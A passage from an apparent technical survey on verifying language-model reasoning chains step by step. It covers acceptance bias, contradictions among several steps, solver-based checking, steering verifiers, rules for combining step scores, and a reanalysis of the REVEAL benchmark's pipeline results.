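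When contradictions are rare, a verifier scores lower on them even if it is fairly good at finding them. Suppose a verifier misses 20% of contradictions and wrongly reports one in 10% of other pairs. Its F1 on contradictions is 0.84 if half of the pairs are contradictions, but 0.48 if only 6% are, because most of its reports are then false. Rarity could explain much of the poor result in the three-way fact task. It does not explain why the prompted models missed so many invalid inferences, because the miss rate does not depend on how common they are, and the examples in the prompts were balanced between the classes.

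**Training on simple factual pairs** is a good explanation for why the T5 classifier rejected more than half of the correct inferences. Its training data paired single claims with evidence, unlike steps that combine several earlier ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on LLM-AggreFact, the fact-checking benchmark that includes part of REVEAL. Most explanations just matched the claim to a passage of text. Few checked a sequence of steps, and even in the dataset where this was most common, only about 0.9% of claims needed it. The analysis probably understates the difficulty, because it dropped the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the benchmark's label.

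Matching text is a poor way to find contradictions because a claim and its contradiction often share nearly all their words. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small verifier on these explanations, and its most common error on general claims was to accept a claim because its wording overlapped with the document's. But on REVEAL's logic task, prompted models accepted too much, which is the opposite of the T5 classifier's problem, so they need a different explanation.

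**Acceptance bias** is a verifier's tendency to call steps correct. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues measured it on wrong-answer solutions to grade-school math problems in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (2025). Given the question and the chain so far, GPT-4o correctly labelled 96% of the correct steps but only 48% of the steps that contained a mathematical or logical error.

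Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found a similar bias on the olympiad problems of Hard2Verify, where Pandit and colleagues had also found that weaker verifiers accept many errors. Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answered, accepted 94.0% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 12.8% of the faulty ones. A more critical prompt changed these figures to 78.6% and 18.0%. With that prompt, a majority vote over eight attempts raised accuracy on correct solutions to 92.1%, but accuracy on faulty ones only to 18.8%. If each attempt had the same 18% chance of finding any given error, voting would probably have lowered accuracy on faulty solutions, because most attempts would miss the error. Since it barely changed, the model seems to miss the same errors repeatedly.

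**Unstated premises** make it hard to judge inferences strictly. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) used a logic program to check chains from three datasets. When the program could not add premises from the question, the source documents or common knowledge, only 0.6% to 3.3% of chains passed. A useful verifier has to fill in ordinary background knowledge, such as that a father is a parent, but one that fills in too much will also supply missing premises for arguments that don't work.

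Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, provide evidence that missing premises are harder to notice than contradictions. They planted errors in chains that make moral judgements about images. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing premises or steps. When a verifier checked each chain five times, it caught the contradictions every time but missed 58% of the omissions all five times. People also found omissions harder to notice, flagging 69% of the chains with contradictions and 39% of those with omissions.

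These results probably overstate how well verifiers detect contradictions in real chains. Mukherjee and colleagues found planted mistakes easier to detect than natural ones. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o labelled 75% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 54% in solutions with natural errors. Park and colleagues also counted a conclusion unsupported by earlier steps as a contradiction, so their category includes some invalid inferences.

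The prompt's wording greatly affected how many omissions the verifier found. It found 31% when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, with false alarms on 20% of clean chains in both cases. The verifier therefore missed some omissions because it hadn't been told what to look for. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%.

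People may miss a bad inference when the conclusion seems plausible. In Park and colleagues' study, people who missed a planted error agreed more with the chain's verdict (an average of 4.08 on a seven-point scale) than people who noticed it (3.30). This does not show that agreement caused them to miss the error, since noticing an error could also reduce agreement. A confident tone lowered detection from 47.0% to 40.5%, which is stronger evidence of a causal effect because the tone was assigned at random.

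There is less evidence about whether plausibility misleads model verifiers. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) collected 232 logical fallacies and found that most models struggled to identify them, but those models are old. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example from software security, in which a model correctly reported a memory bug but relied on an outdated comment to explain it. The model judging the explanation also accepted the comment as accurate. A proper test would give a verifier valid and invalid arguments with equally believable conclusions, and none of these studies does that.

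**Distance between clashing steps** has less support as a reason why contradictions are missed. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave sixteen open-weight models a fact and a series of if-then rules. Most models could follow 128 rules almost perfectly. Other prompts had only five relevant rules, plus a statement denying something that the fact and the first two rules implied, so the expected answer was "Indeterminate". The seven models tuned to answer directly almost never gave that answer, and the nine reasoning models gave it between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time.

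For four of the smaller reasoning models, putting the denial last instead of first raised the score by 25 to 35 points. Two larger models did better when it came first. So the position of a contradiction can matter, but the direction of the effect varied between models, and these prompts were too short to test long distances between contradictory statements.

The low scores also do not prove that the models failed to notice the contradiction. The prompt did not specify an answer for conflicting premises, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so "True" is a defensible answer. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 contradictory sets of relations between objects and told them that they could report an inconsistency. GPT-4o recognised 15% of the contradictions, DeepSeek-R1 58% and OpenAI's o4-mini 99%. Some reasoning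 models can therefore find such contradictions reliably when asked. However, the test contained no consistent sets, so it could not measure false alarms.

### Contradictions among three or more steps

In the running example, step 3 is the claim that the statue opened before the tower. This claim is compatible with either date alone, 1886 for the statue or 1879 for the tower, so a verifier can detect the contradiction only by checking the claim against both dates together.

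The same thing happens with "Ann arrived before Ben", "Ben arrived before Cara" and "Cara arrived before Ann". Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. A verifier that only compares steps in pairs will miss the contradiction, even if every comparison is correct.

Checking triples would solve this case but not the general problem. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that a set of statements can be inconsistent as a whole even if every pair is consistent. In its example, five guests stay in four rooms, and ten statements, one for each pair of guests, say that the two have different rooms. All ten cannot be true, because there are only four rooms for five guests. But any nine can be true, since the two guests in the omitted statement can share a room, so a verifier would have to consider all ten at once to find the contradiction.

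A chain of 20 steps has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million groups of two or more steps. Checking more groups takes more computation and also produces more false alarms. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out that if one reported conflict is enough to reject a text, the chance of a wrong rejection grows with the number of comparisons. With a 1% false alarm rate per pair and independent errors, a verifier that checks every pair would reject about 85% of consistent 20-step chains.

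A verifier that checks each new step against all the earlier ones needs only 20 calls, and each call contains all the steps needed to find a joint contradiction. The hard part is then working out which earlier steps matter.

### Showing only the necessary premises

Before checking a step, Mukherjee and colleagues' method, PARC, has a language model list the earlier steps that the current step directly depends on. The list should be sufficient to check the step, and removing any item should make checking impossible. For step 3 of the running example, the list would contain steps 1 and 2.

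The model then checks separately whether the step contains a mathematical error and whether it is consistent with its premises. Finally, a program looks for accumulation errors, the paper's term for steps that are valid in themselves but depend on a faulty step. The table gives the share of steps labelled correctly in solutions to grade-school problems that have wrong answers.

| Kind of step | GPT-4o, chain so far | GPT-4o, premises only | Llama 3.1 70B, chain so far | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only |
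|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| Contains an error | 48.2 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 75.3 |
| Valid but depends on an error | 13.2 | 44.9 | 12.0 | 57.5 |

The largest improvement is on steps that depend on an earlier error, but it comes mostly from the program. Once the model has found a faulty step and listed the premises, the program can label every step that depends on the faulty one. In the comparison condition, the model had to recognise these steps itself.

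The improvement on steps that contain their own error, 7 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama, is better evidence that the method helps a model find faults. Even this gain may not come entirely from the shorter context, because in PARC the model also checks mathematics and logic separately, while in the comparison condition it gives one label. The reference labels came from OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the paper's authors checked 71 samples and disagreed with five of the error labels.

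PARC also makes models reject more correct steps. On fully correct solutions to the harder MATH problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 90.6% to 51.0%. A weak model may therefore save no work for a person who has to review the steps it rejects.

Finding the premises was comparatively easy. GPT-4o identified over 90% of them in grade-school solutions when it considered all earlier steps together. Asking about one earlier step at a time took more calls and lowered the F1 on correct solutions from 91.5 to 85.6. The model tended to include steps that mattered only indirectly.

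### Translating steps into formal logic

A logic solver can find joint contradictions without comparing every group of steps. It takes a set of formulas and determines whether they can all be true at once. VeriCoT uses a solver called Z3 to check each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it fails after several attempts, the step is "untranslatable".
2. The solver adds the formula to everything established so far. If the formulas cannot all be true, the step is a contradiction.
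3. If there is no contradiction, the solver tries the opposite of the formula. If that is impossible, the step follows.
4. If the step neither follows nor contradicts anything, a language model looks for additional premises in the question, the source or common knowledge. If they are consistent with the earlier formulas and make the step follow, VeriCoT accepts the step. Otherwise, it is "ungrounded".

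VeriCoT thus separates contradictions from inferences that merely lack support, a distinction that is easy to get wrong, as the paper's own example shows. Charlie was born in 2005, and one premise is that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, so Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report "Charlie is at most 15" as inconsistent with this premise. But anyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so by the paper's definitions the claim is ungrounded, not a contradiction.

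Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the translation and the search for premises. ProofWriter contains small sets of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions, and SARA covers US tax law. The last column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Dataset | All chains with a right answer | Chains that passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among rejected chains |
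|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing VeriCoT's check helps predict whether the final answer is right on ProofWriter, whose language is already close to formal logic, but is almost no help on BioASQ. These results do not show how often VeriCoT judges soundness correctly, because they compare its verdicts with final answers rather than with human labels for the steps. Most failures were ungrounded steps, which may occur because the argument has a real gap or because the language model failed to find a premise.

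Feeding VeriCoT's reports back to the model increased the share of its ProofWriter chains that the solver could verify, from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%.

The solver's guarantee applies only to the formulas. If the language model mistranslates a step or invents a false premise, the solver can validly prove a conclusion that is false or that differs from the original step. VeriCoT can use a second language model to judge the premises. That model rated 84% to 93% of the common-knowledge premises acceptable, so some arguments relied on premises that the system's own check would reject.

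Later systems run the solver while the model is still reasoning. *SymStep* (2026) argues that checking only the finished chain lets an error spread to later steps. *LogicTrack* (2026) requires each step to contain its context, an explanation and a new conclusion, which later steps can use only after the solver has verified it. It also writes out background knowledge that a step leaves unstated. Both designs can stop an error from spreading, but they still depend on a faithful translation of each step into the solver's formal language.

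Having the model write its reasoning in a fixed format from the beginning also reduces the translation problem. VERA, a system by Hu and colleagues, does this for security bugs in code. The model records each pointer (a reference to a place in memory), when the program allocates or frees the memory, and the final verdict. Simple programs then check most of the record for consistency with the code and with itself, and a language model handles the parts that need interpretation. This makes it easy to reject a record that lists a bug but concludes "safe". VERA exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that a model judge had missed in free-form explanations. The method works because memory bugs, unlike most everyday arguments, have a small number of well-defined states.

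### Making a verifier stricter from inside

Zhou and colleagues tried to change acceptance bias directly. They noticed that a verifier's written check often just repeated a wrong calculation and approved it. They suspected that a bias toward accepting or rejecting the step was already present in the verifier's hidden state (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) before it wrote the check.

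To find the inclination, they had a verifier check each faulty solution 16 times. They kept the solutions it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step, and recorded its hidden state at the paragraph break just before the relevant check. They used the average difference between the states before correct rejections and those before wrong acceptances as a "strict" direction. They found a "lenient" direction in the same way from correct solutions.

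Adding the strict direction to Qwen3-8B's hidden states reduced wrong acceptances by up to 33.3% on the MATH part of ProcessBench. The lenient direction reduced wrong rejections by up to 56.5%. The written checks also changed. In one case, the original verifier approved simplifying (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, while the stricter one calculated the correct result, x + 59. The state before the check therefore influences the verdict, but the verdict may not have been final at that point, since the new calculation may also have contributed to it.

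Applying the strict direction everywhere also made the verifier reject more correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed VerifySteer, which first uses a small classifier to estimate whether the solution is correct. VerifySteer then makes the verifier stricter if the solution looks wrong, makes it more lenient if the solution looks right, and leaves it unchanged if the estimate is uncertain. It changes the hidden state only at paragraph breaks where that state does not already point in the chosen direction.

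| Verifier and benchmark | Balanced F1 before | With VerifySteer | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 25.1 | 29.7 | 26.0 (4 votes) |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 69.9 | 72.3 | 72.2 (4 votes) |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Hard2Verify | 29.1 | 33.4 | 31.2 (8 votes) |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 41.5 | 51.1 | 42.7 (8 votes) |

VerifySteer matched or beat voting in all four comparisons, using between a seventh and a quarter of the computation. The largest gain was for FARE-20B, a model already trained as a verifier. With VerifySteer, it found the first error in 37.3% of faulty solutions, up from 28.5%, and accepted 81.0% of correct solutions, up from 76.2%. It still failed to locate the first error in more than 60% of faulty solutions, so acceptance bias is only part of the problem on olympiad mathematics. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, so it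 cannot be used on models available only through a company's interface.

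## Combining step verdicts into a verdict on the chain

A per-step pipeline usually rejects a chain if it rejects any step. Given the definition of a sound chain, this rule would always be right if the step verdicts were always correct. Real verifiers make mistakes, so each extra step is another chance to reject a sound chain.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a verifier rejects each sound step with probability a, independently of the other steps. It accepts a sound chain of n steps only if it accepts every step, so it rejects the chain with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n.

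Now suppose a chain has one faulty step, which the verifier misses with probability m. The chain passes only if the verifier misses that step and accepts the other n − 1, so the verifier rejects the chain with probability 1 − m(1 − a)^(n − 1). The table uses a false alarm rate of 5% per step and a miss rate of 40%.

| Steps | Sound chains rejected | Faulty chains rejected | Balanced F1 | Accuracy if 80% of chains are faulty | Accuracy if 20% are faulty |
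|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 65.7% | 0.73 | 68.9% | 78.3% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 84.9% | 0.50 | 75.1% | 45.7% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 96.8% | 0.14 | 78.9% | 25.5% |

The verifier flags the faulty step 60% of the time at every chain length, but it rejects a larger share of faulty chains as they get longer because there are more sound steps it can wrongly reject. At 20 steps, it rejects 84.9% of faulty chains. That includes the 24.9% of faulty chains in which it misses the error and rejects a sound step instead, so anyone trying to repair those chains would start in the wrong place.

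If a verifier rejects every chain in which it flags a step, the effect of chain length on its accuracy depends on how many chains in the test set are faulty. If 80% are faulty, as in REVEAL, accuracy rises with length, but only because the verifier gets closer to rejecting every chain, which would score 80%. If only 20% are faulty, the same verifier's accuracy falls toward 20%. Balanced F1 falls in both cases. The effect is mild in REVEAL because its chains average only 3.4 steps. To reject no more than 5% of sound 20-step chains, a verifier needs a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per step.

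### Errors that are not independent

The formulas assume that a verifier's mistakes on different steps are independent. But a verifier that is biased against a chain's style or lacks knowledge of its subject will probably make several mistakes in the same chain. If the false alarm rate is 9% per step in half of the sound chains and 1% in the other half, the average is still 5%, but the verifier rejects 51.5% of sound 20-step chains instead of 64.2%. In the extreme case, where all the false alarms fall in the same 5% of sound chains, it rejects 5% of sound chains at any length. The figures that assume independence therefore indicate a risk more than they predict the actual rate, which only a test on whole chains can show.

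Mistakes in sorting the steps add to the false alarms. If a pipeline labels a sound inference as a factual claim, it looks for a passage that supports the conclusion and usually finds none. Suppose this happens to 5% of sound steps and the wrong check rejects 90% of them. The false alarm rate per step then rises from 5% to 9.25%, and the share of sound 20-step chains rejected rises from 64.2% to 85.6%. Sorting mistakes can also hide errors, because a false factual claim labeled as an inference is checked only for its logic.

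### Minimum, product, mean and last step

Many verifiers give each step a score, which allows other rules for combining them. Suppose a verifier scores the four steps about the two monuments 0.95, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and scores every step of a sound 20-step chain 0.95.

| Rule | Two monuments (faulty) | Sound 20-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.95 |
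| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the minimum gets both chains right. Taking the minimum is the same as rejecting a chain if any step scores below the threshold. If the scores are accurate and independent probabilities, their product is the probability that every step is sound, but it penalises long chains heavily when the verifier tends to score sound steps below 1. With the mean, high scores on good steps can offset a low score on a bad one. The last step's score works only if the verifier lowers it in response to earlier errors.

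In published tests, the choice of combining rule matters less than this example suggests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, used a process reward model to choose the best of 16 chains for multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Across the five models that wrote the chains, the chosen answer was right an average of 65.4% of the time with the minimum step score, 65.2% with the product, 64.5% with the last step's score and 64.1% with the mean. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) also found little difference between the product, minimum and mean.

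Both studies compared chains written for the same question and scored the final answer. Such chains tend to be similar in length, so the product's penalty for length probably mostly cancels out. It would not cancel out for a verifier that applies one threshold to chains of very different lengths.

The best rule also depends on whether an error affects one step or several. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scored each step by how unusual a model's internal activity was, then used the most unusual step to predict whether the run had failed. That rule was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. Averaging the three most unusual steps worked better on arithmetic, where a wrong answer disturbed several steps slightly. Using only the most unusual step worked better on agent tasks, where the step at which the model gave up dominated the score.

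### Tuning the threshold on held-out chains

A threshold chosen for single steps doesn't control the rate of false alarms on whole chains. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) instead set the threshold using whole chains. They take chains with correct final answers, record the highest suspicion value each chain reaches at any step, and place the threshold so that only a chosen share of those maxima exceed it. The method doesn't assume that step scores are independent, because the maxima already reflect any dependence between them.

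The guarantee is that the false alarm rate will stay below a chosen level, with at most a chosen probability of failure. Setting both the level and the probability to 5% requires at least 59 held-out chains with right answers. The guarantee holds only for chains from the same source as the held-out ones, so a threshold tuned on short chains may fail on long ones.

A verifier can keep false alarms low by rarely rejecting anything, so the measure of suspicion matters too. E-valuator divides the likelihood of the scores so far in a chain with a wrong final answer by their likelihood in a chain with a right one. A simple classifier estimates this ratio at each step. The methods compared as follows on HotpotQA, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%.

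| Method | False alarm rate | Wrong-answer chains caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score with a tuned threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Ratio with a tuned threshold | 31% | 78% |

"False alarm" here means rejecting a chain whose final answer was right, even if its reasoning was faulty. Applying the method to the soundness of the reasoning would require held-out chains that people had checked step by step.

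### Checking more than once

Another option is to repeat the whole check and combine the verdicts. Suppose one check finds a certain error 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound chain 5% of the time. With five independent checks, a majority vote finds the error only 16% of the time, but almost never rejects a sound chain. Rejecting the chain if any check reports an error raises detection to 83%, but also rejects 23% of sound chains.

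*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that majority voting barely changed the results on olympiad proofs, while rejecting a proof if any check found an error improved them steadily as the number of checks grew. The best version of this method checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, it accepted 85.7% of correct proofs and rejected 84.2% of flawed ones. A single check accepted 92.3% of correct proofs and rejected about 68% of flawed ones, judging from its balanced F1 of 0.780.

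Some of those extra false alarms may be real errors that the human graders missed. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that their method had rejected but the graders had marked correct. For GPT-5, 9 of 20 objections identified a critical error, 9 were minor and 2 were nonsense. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The reviewers were judging their own method, but the contrast between the models suggests that rejecting a proof on any objection works much better with a strong verifier than with a weak one.

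Several verifiers can also check the same step. *VERDICT* (2026) uses three and rejects a step if they disagree too much, even when their average confidence is high.

A verifier can also weigh the objections before counting them. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module, assuming that the results it uses are correct. In one example, the check caught a module that misused an earlier lemma. The lemma established that a set cannot contain both d and −d, but the module treated it as proving that all the set's nonzero elements had the same sign.

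A separate model call then reads all the objections and decides which ones matter, given a description of how strict to be, so a typo need not make a proof fail. On Hard2Verify, eight combined runs found about 90% of the faulty steps, the same as eight direct checks of the original proofs, but reported fewer false errors. If the model silently repairs a flaw while rewriting a proof, later checks of the rewrite will miss it, so Barkallah and colleagues include an optional comparison of the original and rewritten proofs.

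### Tracking which steps depend on which

A faulty step can make later steps look fine. In the running example, "The answer is the Statue of Liberty" follows from step 3, so a verifier that treats every earlier step as a premise accepts it, even after rejecting step 3. ARES, which You, Xue and colleagues (2025) present in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, uses only the steps that have passed as premises:

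1. Start with the given facts.
2. Estimate the probability that the premises kept so far imply the next step.
3. Keep that step as a premise with the same probability, and move on.
4. Repeat the whole process many times, and average each step's probabilities to get its score.

If step 3 gets a probability of 0.1, it survives in about a tenth of the runs. Step 4 has support only in those runs, so its score is also about 0.1.

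The guarantee in the paper's title covers only sampling error. For a ten-step chain, 265 runs give a 90% probability that every score is within 0.1 of its exact value. That exact value is the score the underlying language model would give with unlimited runs, so if the model consistently accepts a bad inference, more runs won't correct the mistake.

ARES did best on artificial proofs from which You and colleagues had removed a necessary rule. They counted every step that relied on that rule as wrong. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES had a macro-F1 of 90.3, against 62.8 for one call that judged all the steps and 49.1 for checking each step against all earlier ones. On PRMBench, where the mathematical solutions are more natural, ARES scored 64.0 and the single call 64.3. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the single call scored 67.5 and ARES 63.6.

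The large gain does not carry over to verdicts on whole chains. If each judgement is a plain yes or no, ARES and a verifier that keeps every earlier step must reject the same step first, because they have the same premises up to that point. The any-step rule therefore gives both the same verdict on the chain. ARES mainly helps label the steps after an error. It also makes the last step's score more informative. Using that score alone, ARES picked the original solution over an altered copy in 66% of PRMBench pairs, compared with 24% for the verifier that keeps every step.

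The first step a verifier rejects may also come after the real mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO, a method for tracing an error to its origin. PRO checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it supports the next step. Without a source to check it against, the false date in step 2 of the running example looks plausible, but it does not support the claim in step 3 that the statue opened first. PRO would re-examine those two steps more closely, list up to five possible origins, and try repairing each one. Changing 1879 to 1889 removes the conflict, which is evidence that step 2 is the origin.

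On grade-school solutions from ProcessBench, PRO with Qwen2.5-72B located the first error in 76.8% of faulty solutions, compared with 65.7% for a single verdict. It accepted 90.7% of correct solutions, compared with 93.3% for the single verdict. The trade-off was much worse on medical reasoning with planted errors. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located 40.0% of the errors, up from 17.8%, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.3% to 28.9%. PRO checks each step in both directions, which gives it more chances to flag an error and may explain part of the rise in false alarms. Its advantage over Graph of Verification, which checks only forwards, grew with the length of artificial arithmetic problems, as expected if the benefit comes from tracing errors that spread.

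### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as separate costs

The best combination rule depends on how harmful it is to accept a faulty step compared with rejecting a sound one. If accepting a faulty step is nine times as harmful, a verifier with accurate probabilities should reject any step with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of how a verifier can learn when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections do unequal harm. The learner sees one chain at a time and names the first faulty step, if any, and an expert then gives the correct verdict. Naming a step too late, or missing the fault entirely, counts as a wrong acceptance, and naming a step too early counts as a wrong rejection. The theory assumes that one verifier in a known set of candidates is always right, and addresses how many mistakes the learner can make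 in total.

Allowing even one or two wrong acceptances may prevent many wrong rejections. With 1,024 candidates, the paper's bounds allow up to 1,023 mistakes in total if the learner may never accept a faulty chain, 44 if it may do so once, and 18 if it may do so twice. A learner that treats both kinds of mistake alike and follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most 10. These bounds describe the worst case and assume a list of candidates that includes a perfect one, which real language models do not have.

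Missed errors become more important than false alarms when the verifier checks each step as the model writes it. The model can retry a wrongly rejected step, but a wrongly accepted one stays in the chain. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and therefore completes 20 steps without error only 12% of the time. If it retries every rejected step, the verifier from the first table raises this to about 40%, assuming independent errors. Eliminating that verifier's false alarms would raise it only to 42%, but halving its miss rate would raise it to 63%.

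Balcan and colleagues also prove that a verifier for this use may need to learn from its own mistakes. After the verifier wrongly rejects a step, the model may propose kinds of steps it would never have proposed otherwise. Training data collected with a perfect verifier contains no such steps, so the learned verifier can first encounter them in use and accept a faulty one.

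## The first direct comparison: REVEAL's pipeline against one verdict

Jacovi and colleagues also used REVEAL's labels to compare a per-step pipeline with a single verdict on the same 1,002 chains. The pipeline had the higher macro-F1 with all four language models they tested, by 13 to 36 points. Part of that gain comes from the high share of faulty chains in REVEAL, but for two of the models a real improvement remains.

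The paper presents REVEAL as the first fully labelled benchmark of its kind for information-seeking questions. It does not claim to be the first to compare the two designs, since Uesato and colleagues had already done so on mathematics in 2022, using trained reward models of both kinds. REVEAL's comparison uses prompted models and tests them against human labels for every step.

### The two designs

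The single-verdict prompt contained the evidence passages, the question and the whole chain. It ended with the words "The answer is:", and the model completed it with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

The pipeline prompted the same model to judge each step's relevance and type, and then its factual support, its logic or both. The prompts for relevance and type included the question and the full chain. The prompt for factual support included one passage, and the prompt for logic included the earlier steps.

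A fixed rule then rejected the chain if these answers implied that any step was incorrect. The relevance question had no effect, because the models labeled every step relevant. The paper does not explain how the pipeline combined the answers when a step had two or three passages, or what happened when a model misclassified an inference as a fact and there was no passage to check it against.

| Verifier | Design | Macro-F1 | F1, faulty chains | F1, sound chains |
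|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | Single verdict | 41.5 | 54.0 | 29.3 |
| Flan-UL2 | Pipeline | 54.4 | 79.5 | 29.3 |
| Flan-PaLM | Single verdict | 39.4 | 38.6 | 40.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | Pipeline | 58.1 | 84.3 | 31.9 |
| PaLM-2-L | Single verdict | 61.9 | 72.4 | 51.4 |
| PaLM-2-L | Pipeline | 76.4 | 87.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3 | Single verdict | 35.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-3 | Pipeline | 71.9 | 87.2 | 56.7 |
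| Always "faulty" | None | 44.4 | 88.9 | 0 |
| Always "sound" | None | 16.6 | 0 | 33.3 |

All four models date from 2022 or 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the difference between the designs may still matter. On the project's web page, Jacovi and colleagues conclude that verifiers improve when they predict specific errors in each step separately, though there is still "a lot of headroom" for improvement.

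### How much of the gain is real

Three of the four single verdicts had a lower macro-F1 than a program that rejects every chain. That program also has a higher F1 on faulty chains than any of the pipelines. The paper attributes the pipeline's advantage mainly to its higher F1 on faulty chains, but a verifier can raise that score just by rejecting more often.

F1 on sound chains is more informative, because a verifier cannot score well on it by rejecting everything. With the pipeline, this F1 rose for PaLM-2-L and GPT-3, stayed the same for Flan-UL2 and fell for Flan-PaLM. Flan-UL2 and Flan-PaLM both ended up below 33.3, the score a verifier would get by accepting every chain.

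The two F1 scores and the number of chains in each class are enough to estimate how often each verifier made each kind of mistake. These estimates could be off by a few points, because the published scores are rounded and averaged over five sets of worked examples.

| Verifier | Design | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | Single verdict | 59% | 42% | 0.48 |
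| Flan-UL2 | Pipeline | 23% | 67% | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM | Single verdict | 76% | 0% | 0.39 |
| Flan-PaLM | Pipeline | 14% | 70% | 0.44 |
| PaLM-2-L | Single verdict | 42% | 7% | 0.71 |
| PaLM-2-L | Pipeline | 20% | 14% | 0.83 |
| GPT-3 | Single verdict | 79% | 5% | 0.34 |
| GPT-3 | Pipeline | 16% | 35% | 0.73 |

The single verdicts were strongly biased toward acceptance. GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM accepted more than three quarters of the faulty chains. The pipelines accepted far fewer faulty chains but rejected more sound ones, and for Flan-PaLM the pipeline largely replaced a bias toward acceptance with a bias toward rejection. Flan-UL2 scored slightly below chance (0.50) with either design.

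A stricter verifier can score higher without judging any better. Randomly rejecting a fixed share of the chains that the single verdicts accepted, with the share chosen to maximize macro-F1, would raise GPT-3's score from 35.6 to about 52, Flan-PaLM's from 39.4 to about 53, and Flan-UL2's from 41.5 to about 50. The Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2 pipelines beat these figures by only about five points.

For PaLM-2-L and GPT-3, the pipeline separated faulty chains from sound ones better than the single verdict did. Adding random rejections to PaLM-2-L's single verdict would barely raise its score, which would stay at about 62, while its pipeline scored 76.4. GPT-3's pipeline scored about 20 points higher than random rejections could explain.

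### Where the false alarms came from

Flan-PaLM's pipeline rejected about 70% of sound chains, far more than expected from the error rates of its separate checks. Judging from its step-level scores, the checks rejected about 7% of supported facts and 5% of valid inferences. If these errors were independent, the pipeline would reject a sound chain with two facts and one inference about 18% of the time.

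The most likely cause is the question about each step's type, because a sound inference mistaken for a fact usually fails the fact check. The pipeline using Flan-UL2, the worst of the four models at sorting steps by type, rejected 67% of sound chains, while the one using PaLM-2-L, the best, rejected 14%.

Four models are too few to establish the cause, and the paper doesn't report which stage rejected each chain. Rerunning the pipeline with the annotators' type labels would show whether errors in sorting the steps are the cause. If they are, Flan-PaLM's poor result is evidence against asking a weak model to sort the steps, not against checking them one by one.

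### A test of fact checking more than logic

The comparison hardly tests whether either design can find an invalid inference. Of the 1,002 chains, 802 were faulty, and about 775 (77.3% of all chains) had a step without full support. About 185 chains had an invalid inference, but only about 27 of those had no other fault. The other 158 or so also had a step without full support, so a verifier could reject them without detecting the invalid inference.

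| Hypothetical verifier | Faulty chains caught | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on facts, never checks logic | 97% | 96 |
| Perfect on logic, never checks facts | 23% | 38 |

So a perfect logic checker would score lower than a program that rejects everything. This explains how GPT-3's pipeline could come second with 71.9 even though GPT-3 missed about three quarters of the invalid inferences when judging them one at a time.

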